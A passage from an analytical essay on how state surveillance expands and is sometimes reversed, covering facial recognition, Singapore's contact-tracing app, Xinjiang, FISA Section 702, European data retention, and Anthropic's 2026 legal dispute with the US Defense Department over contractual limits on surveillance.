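Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, and the vans may have gone to areas where more Black people live. The evidence of bias is stronger for retrospective facial recognition, in which police compare a photograph with images they already hold. In tests published in December 2025, the algorithm British police were using falsely matched 5.5% of Black subjects and 4.0% of Asian subjects at one setting, but only 0.04% of white subjects. The Home Office says it has found an unbiased replacement, which forces can adopt from 2027.

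One of campaigners' most common objections in the early years was that the systems made too many errors. As accuracy has improved, those who relied on this objection have lost much of their case. But greater accuracy gives more reason to worry about what a government could do with the systems. A camera that is right 99.5% of the time would be far more useful for tracking opponents than one that is wrong nine times out of ten.

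### Singapore's contact tracing

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. If someone tested positive, health officials could find their contacts. The minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in June that the data was purely for contact tracing. The government later added a small token for people without a suitable phone, and announced that people would need the app or the token to enter many public places. By early January 2021, almost 80% of residents had signed up.

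Answering a question in parliament on 4 January 2021, a minister said the police could use the data, because Singapore's criminal procedure code already let them order anyone to hand over data for an investigation. Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he hadn't thought of this law when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power in a murder case.

Police could legally use the health app's database from the day the app launched, because an old general power covered it, as it would have covered almost any new database in Singapore. Nobody had decided to turn the app into a police tool, so people had no separate decision to object to.

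Police access to Singapore's contact-tracing data caused an outcry by the country's standards. Within a month the government passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Some opposition members wanted to restrict the data to contact tracing. Only a few hundred people asked the government to delete their data, while several hundred thousand more joined the programme. This growth is not good evidence of approval, because the coming entry rules gave people a strong reason to join.

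When the government shut the programme down in early 2023, it said it had deleted the data, apart from records connected with one murder case. This is a clear but small case of function creep. The public learned of it within a year of the launch and won real limits, and the system ended when the emergency did. The broken assurance may matter more than the data, because people will remember it the next time the government asks them to install something.

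### Xinjiang and Moscow

The Chinese government presented its measures in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and an attack on a market there in May 2014 killed more than 30. That month the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign. Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party leader in August 2016, by which time the police were seeking bids for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Mass detentions began in 2017. Some estimates put the number of people held at a million or more.

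The platform gathers records from checkpoints, cameras, phones, medical and utility records, and home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers used to enter data and published an analysis of it in 2019. Through the app, officers received instructions to investigate people who used unusual amounts of electricity, had stopped using a smartphone, or avoided their neighbours. Officials could also report donations to mosques. According to Sania and colleagues, other software linked to the region's cameras purportedly detected whether a face was Uyghur.

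According to a leaked Chinese document published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and arrested another 706, so about two in three of those flagged were detained.

Sania and colleagues found that the platform used simple rules to choose people for detention, although advanced software collected much of the data. It also needed a lot of staff. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertised security jobs in the region in the year after Chen arrived. Because the surveillance relied on a huge police force as well as machines, it doesn't yet show that automation lets a government manage without people who could refuse orders.

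Xinjiang is a poor example of gradual normalisation. Some earlier measures had come in steps, but the move to mass detention took about a year, as checkpoints and new police stations appeared on the streets. Residents could see it happening, but almost nobody inside the region could safely object. The dictatorship was already in power, so it didn't need a coup or invasion to turn on part of its own population. The UN's human rights office said in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

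Moscow's Sfera had a more ordinary beginning. Sania and colleagues describe it as a way of modernising the metro, where passengers could pay by showing their faces to a camera. In 2022 it helped police detain 141 people for protesting. Many people who had protested before said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before anyone had planned a demonstration. A 2022 law on biometric data exempted the police and security services from its limits. Sfera's use changed seriously in a short time, but Russia was already jailing opponents before the cameras had facial recognition.

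### AI in intelligence agencies

The public knows least about the agencies with the strongest powers. For *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, the London-based group Privacy International tried to find out how intelligence agencies use AI, mainly in Britain. Its researchers had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements.

In 2024 the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. In July 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that Amazon's cloud company would host data for British agencies.

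Privacy International also concludes that the agencies can probably analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. These inferences are reasonable, because commercial software can do most of these things and the agencies have more data than most companies. But evidence that an agency has the computers and the capability doesn't show that it has used them on a particular journalist or party. The group also suspects that most other countries' agencies also work with few restrictions, but its evidence for this is weaker still, since it studied mainly one country.

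Even the agencies may not know everything they hold. In a report released in 2023, a panel advising the US director of national intelligence recommended that the agencies first catalogue the commercial data they were buying. In Britain, Privacy International found that the government continues to exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules it applies to others. Outsiders can date the steps in Croydon and Singapore because the police and ministers announced them or had to answer questions about them. They would not know the date if GCHQ gave its old intercepts to a language model.

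## Country data and case records: how often decline is gradual and how often it is reversed

Histories of single systems can show that freedom sometimes erodes without a sudden break. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need data from many countries over many years. The best data of this kind measure democracy as a whole rather than surveillance.

### Whether rupture has become rare

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo found that three ways of dismantling a democracy had become less common since the Cold War: coups whose leaders make no promise to restore democracy, "executive coups" in which an elected leader suspends the constitution, and blatant fraud on election day. Three others had become more common. Two were promissory coups, whose leaders say they are saving democracy and will soon hold elections, and tilting elections well in advance,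 for example by keeping rivals off the air. The third, and the one gradualists describe, is executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one, usually by legal means.

Bermeo thought democracy was particularly hard to defend when the situation was fluid and ill-defined, which is close to what Mayer's philologist described. But she also concluded that the newer kinds of backsliding were easier to reverse than the old ones and led to shorter, milder dictatorships. Coups still happen too, as in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, where soldiers took power between 2020 and 2023.

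Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg's *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019) identifies 217 episodes of autocratisation, meaning any substantial move away from democracy, in 109 countries between 1900 and 2017. It uses an index from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which combines experts' ratings of such things as press freedom into a score from 0 to 1 for each country. A decline counted as an episode if it added up to at least 0.1, whether it took one year or ten. In the wave that began in 1994, about 70% of episodes were democratic erosion, in which leaders gain power legally and then gradually undermine democratic institutions without abolishing them. Before then, the usual routes were coups, invasions and sudden suspensions of democracy.

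This is the best evidence that countries now usually lose democracy without a rupture. However, the index measures democracy, not how badly a state treats people. Lührmann and Lindberg wrote that panic was not warranted because the recent declines were relatively mild. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Lindberg has since observed that this wave is slower and typically less violent than those of the twentieth century. Ruptures may therefore have become rare when democracies decline but remain common before mass killing.

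According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, 41% of the world's people lived in autocratising countries in 2025, up from 9% in 2005. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* reports that nearly a quarter of countries are backsliding. The figures for people are worse than the figures for countries partly because a few of the countries have very large populations. V-Dem estimates that 74% of people live in autocracies, as Democracy Without Borders reports, and India alone accounts for about 18 of those percentage points.

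V-Dem's findings on the United States don't fit the gradualist account. V-Dem describes Donald Trump's second term as a concentration of power in the presidency at a speed unprecedented in modern history. Its measure of how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, though its ratings of elections stayed stable. If V-Dem is right, American democracy declined suddenly without a coup or a suspended constitution, and people who failed to resist can't have been lulled by small steps over many years.

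### Whether the experts have become stricter

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether there had been much global decline. Instead of expert ratings, they used indicators that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, by how much they win, and whether leaders get around term limits. These showed little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that these indicators miss, or that experts might have become harsher, perhaps because of widespread talk of a crisis of democracy. They couldn't rule out the first explanation, but said the existing evidence didn't justify it.

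A small drift in expert standards could substantially distort the index. If experts marked every country down by an extra 0.005 each year, the index would fall by 0.05 over ten years with no real change anywhere, which is half the fall Lührmann and Lindberg required for an episode. Levari's experiments suggest such a drift is possible, since people widened their idea of a threat as threats became rarer. But if experts had instead got used to small abuses, as gradualists think the public does, they would rate countries too generously and the true decline would be worse than the index indicates.

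Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues (2024), many of whom work with V-Dem, replied that choosing and coding "objective" indicators also takes judgement, and that these indicators cover only part of what democracy means. For example, an election can be close even though the government controls most of the television channels. Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic and found little evidence that they had. Our World in Data (2022) compared the leading measures of democracy and found that they agree on a recent decline, which it calls substantial but uncertain and limited.

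The dispute is a problem for gradualists because the subtler the steps, the more the evidence for them depends on judgement. But subtle steps should eventually have visible results. A government that has spent ten years tilting elections in its favour should lose fewer of them. If governments worldwide are losing elections about as often as before, many leaders who have weakened democracy have not yet secured their hold on power.

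### How often countries recover

*When autocratization is reversed*, by Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem (2025), defines a U-turn as a decline in democracy closely followed by a recovery. Of all episodes of autocratisation since 1900, 52% became U-turns, and 73% of those in the last thirty years did. About 90% of U-turns restored democracy to its earlier level or better. Brazil and Zambia are recent examples.

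These figures count strongly against the idea that decline is usually irreversible, though some of the recoveries may not last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr, 2025) found that most recent recoveries of this kind were followed by renewed decline within about five years. The two findings are compatible because a country can recover, decline and recover again, so how researchers classify it depends on when they stop counting.

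Neither study covers what happened to the surveillance the old government had built. A change of government can at least expose it. Poland's governing party lost its majority in 2023, and the next year the new justice minister told parliament that the state had used Pegasus, a program for hacking phones, against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One has to look at particular cases to find out whether governments give up such powers.

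### Surveillance that governments stopped or cut back

In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts the committee's finding that the government had consistently watched people without warrants because of their political views. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and companies had been handing over copies of international telegrams since 1945. The NSA stopped collecting the telegrams in May 1975, while investigators were looking into the practice. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1972 that the government needed warrants to wiretap purely domestic groups. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence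 Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires the government to persuade a special court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent.

FISA is still in force, but after the September 11 attacks the Bush administration bypassed the court because it found the procedure too burdensome. The public learned of this in 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. Section 702 lets the court approve a whole programme aimed at foreigners abroad for up to a year, without an order for each target. The government still needs individual orders to target Americans or people inside the United States. Officials broke the 1978 limit secretly in an emergency, and Congress later legalised much of what they had done. This fits the ratchet better than the boiling frog, because the limit didn't weaken gradually.

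Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records partly because Snowden had exposed it, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had found it illegal, and a federal appeals court had agreed in May 2015 that the statute didn't authorise it. The statute was also due to expire on 1 June, so Congress had to vote. The new law left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those of particular targets and their contacts. The NSA still received about 534 million call records in 2017, for only 40 targets. In 2018 it began deleting several years of records because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and it suspended the programme early the next year. The oversight board later reported that the replacement programme had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

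A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep their customers' metadata for between six months and two years. Digital Rights Ireland, a small campaign group, sued the Irish government that year, and in April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the directive because it covered everyone, including people with no link to any crime. Britain passed a replacement law within about a week of announcing it. In 2016 the court ruled against general retention in national laws too, but it has since loosened that limit in steps, giving its reasons publicly. In 2020 it accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. In 2024 it let governments require companies to store everyone's internet addresses, under certain safeguards, even to pursue copyright infringement.

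Britain has scrapped identity cards twice. It introduced them in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and by 1950 some 39 government agencies were using the register. That December a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and Winston Churchill's government abolished the cards in 1952. The health service kept using the register's numbers. Parliament approved new cards in 2006, but only about 15,000 people got them. Both parties in the coalition that took office in May 2010 had promised to abolish the cards, and in early 2011 the government shredded the hard drives that held the new register. In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a digital identity that people would need to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition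 against it, and in January 2026 the government dropped the requirement.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud by linking records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and flagging people for investigation. Officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system chose people. The government didn't appeal. But the judgment concerned only that law, and in 2024 the Dutch senate approved another, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and companies pool data to fight crime and fraud.

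In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. The San Francisco police weren't using it at the time, so the ban had little immediate effect on them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that some of the city's officers had since asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. From 2023 its police also received live alerts from a private camera network, which the public learned about two years later.

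Cities that dropped Flock had the same difficulty with cameras they didn't control. Austin let its contract end in 2025 after residents objected. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract that August after state officials found that Flock had given a federal border agency access to Illinois plate data. Flock took down most of the cameras and then put them back without permission, so the city covered them until the company removed them. A driver in either city can still pass a camera that belongs to a shop, a homeowners' association or the next town.

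### Section 702 and the use of expiry dates

With an expiry clause, a law's supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to repeal it. Section 702 is a good test of expiry clauses because Congress has included one every time it has renewed the law.

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | Passed Section 702, to expire at the end of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years |
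| January 2018 | Renewed it for almost six years, with new rules for FBI searches |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, with tighter FBI rules but wider powers to collect |
| April 2026 | Passed short extensions, eventually to 12 June |
| June 2026 | Let it lapse |

Under Section 702, the NSA and other agencies pick foreign targets abroad, and American companies must hand over the targets' communications. The agencies had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search these communications for a particular American's messages without a warrant, and critics have tried to change this at each renewal. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212.

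The renewals have produced limits. In 2024 Congress required more training and supervision for FBI searches and permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. The two-year term was also the shortest Congress had ever given in a renewal, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. But the same law added drug trafficking to the purposes of collection and widened the range of companies that have to cooperate. A deadline gives both supporters and opponents of surveillance a chance to bargain.

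The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls the 2025 increase slight, though it was about a third. Most of the fall came before Congress passed the new law, as the number had already dropped to about 57,000 in 2023. The FBI had tightened its own rules after the surveillance court criticised its searches. It also knew that Congress would soon have to vote on the law, which may have contributed to the fall.

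In April 2026, supporters of Section 702 couldn't agree on a renewal. A bipartisan group was holding out for a warrant requirement, and Congress passed a ten-day extension in the middle of the night (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). By early June, a three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting head of national intelligence. *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Democrats who had long supported the law refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. Some Republican leaders were uneasy too. Section 702 expired on 12 June, its first meaningful lapse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

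The collection didn't stop, because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March. In *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Congressional Research Service interprets the law as keeping existing orders in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, which wants stronger privacy rules, says they expire in March 2027. Companies can't easily refuse to comply in the meantime. When an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo stopped complying, and the court ordered it to continue. If Congress does nothing before the orders expire, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, as it did before 2007. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order in case one is needed to fill the gap.

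Supporters have tried to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Officials warned that delay would endanger lives, and the government says more than three-fifths of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme. Some supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the law, told *The Intercept* that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

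Expiry dates therefore kept Section 702 under debate for eighteen years, which gives some protection against people forgetting that a power is unusual, but they did much less to limit the collection itself. The lapse also took an unusual event, since many of the Democrats who blocked renewal were reacting to the person who would control the programme rather than to the programme. When they voted earlier, they had assumed that someone they trusted would be in charge. The expiry date let them reconsider, but by then the system was running and could continue for nine months without their consent.

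### A supplier's attempt to limit surveillance

Legislatures and courts imposed most of these limits, but in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose one by contract. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2024. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Around September 2025 the department asked it to drop both prohibitions and allow "all lawful uses", according to The Washington Times (2026).

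Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the appeals court's account of events. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

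The department said it didn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having a say in lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) defends that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. There is also a democratic argument for the department's position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

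Anthropic's position matters for surveillance because a "lawful" use standard still allows so much of it. American agencies have bought location data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and using a model to analyse such data for the whole population might be legal. A contractual ban would cover that use even if Congress had never considered it.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled for the company. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond. MeriTalk reported that her order permanently blocked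 one of the designations but left the department free to lawfully choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk. At a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth and had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, while Henderson had sharply criticised the decision (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

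On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

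Neither court had to decide whether a supplier should be able to limit surveillance. Even if Anthropic won completely, the department could buy from another company. If five companies could supply a suitable model and each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse about 3% of the time. A designation that threatens a company's other business makes refusal less likely. Soldiers who refused orders in 1989 were hard to replace at short notice, but a government with several suppliers can often replace one that refuses. A supplier's refusal can still bring a proposed use to public attention, as this one did, and give legislators a reason to write the limit into law.

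### What the reversals have in common

| Reversal | Did exposure help? | Did a court case help? | Was there a deadline? | Was it cheap to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA, 1978 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| US bulk phone records, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU data retention, 2014 | No, it was public | Yes | No | No |
| British identity cards, 2010 | No, they were public | No | An election | Fairly, with few cards in use |
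| SyRI, 2020 | Partly | Yes | No | Fairly |
| City bans on facial recognition | Mostly not | No | No | Yes, where police weren't using it |
| Cities that dropped Flock | Yes | No | Contract renewal | Yes, the cameras are leased |

None of these features appears in every case. Exposure mattered most for secret programmes. Court cases mattered where someone had the right to sue, which is harder to establish when a programme is secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. A few months later Snowden's documents gave other plaintiffs the proof they needed to challenge the collection of phone records.

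Leasing cameras, as towns do under the Flock contracts, may be a practical way to weaken Volokh's cost mechanism. A town that leases pays every year, so people who object to the expense still have a reason to vote against the cameras. The drawback, as Evanston found, is that the company owns the equipment.

Most of these reversals were partial. Governments gave up a particular programme or law but kept the general ability to conduct surveillance, or regained it in another form within a few years. The British register is the clearest exception, because the government destroyed the data before the system covered many people. These cases support a weaker claim than lock-in. Democracies can reverse surveillance powers, but opponents may have to win repeatedly because supporters can wait for another emergency or bill.

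These cases can't show how often reversal happens, because they are the ones people wrote about. A government that quietly cancels or keeps a database gets little attention, and secret programmes that nobody exposed are missing. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list a set of powers when governments adopted them and then follow every one.

The Patriot Act of 2001 comes close to such a list, because Congress gave sixteen of its surveillance provisions the same expiry date, the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, one of which the NSA used to collect phone records in bulk, until both lapsed in March 2020. After nearly two decades, only the two provisions that still had expiry dates had ended. That may be partly because Congress kept expiry dates for the most disputed powers, which were the most likely to lapse anyway. The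 sixteen also differ greatly in importance, and one of them protects the public by letting people sue when officials wrongly disclose what they have intercepted.
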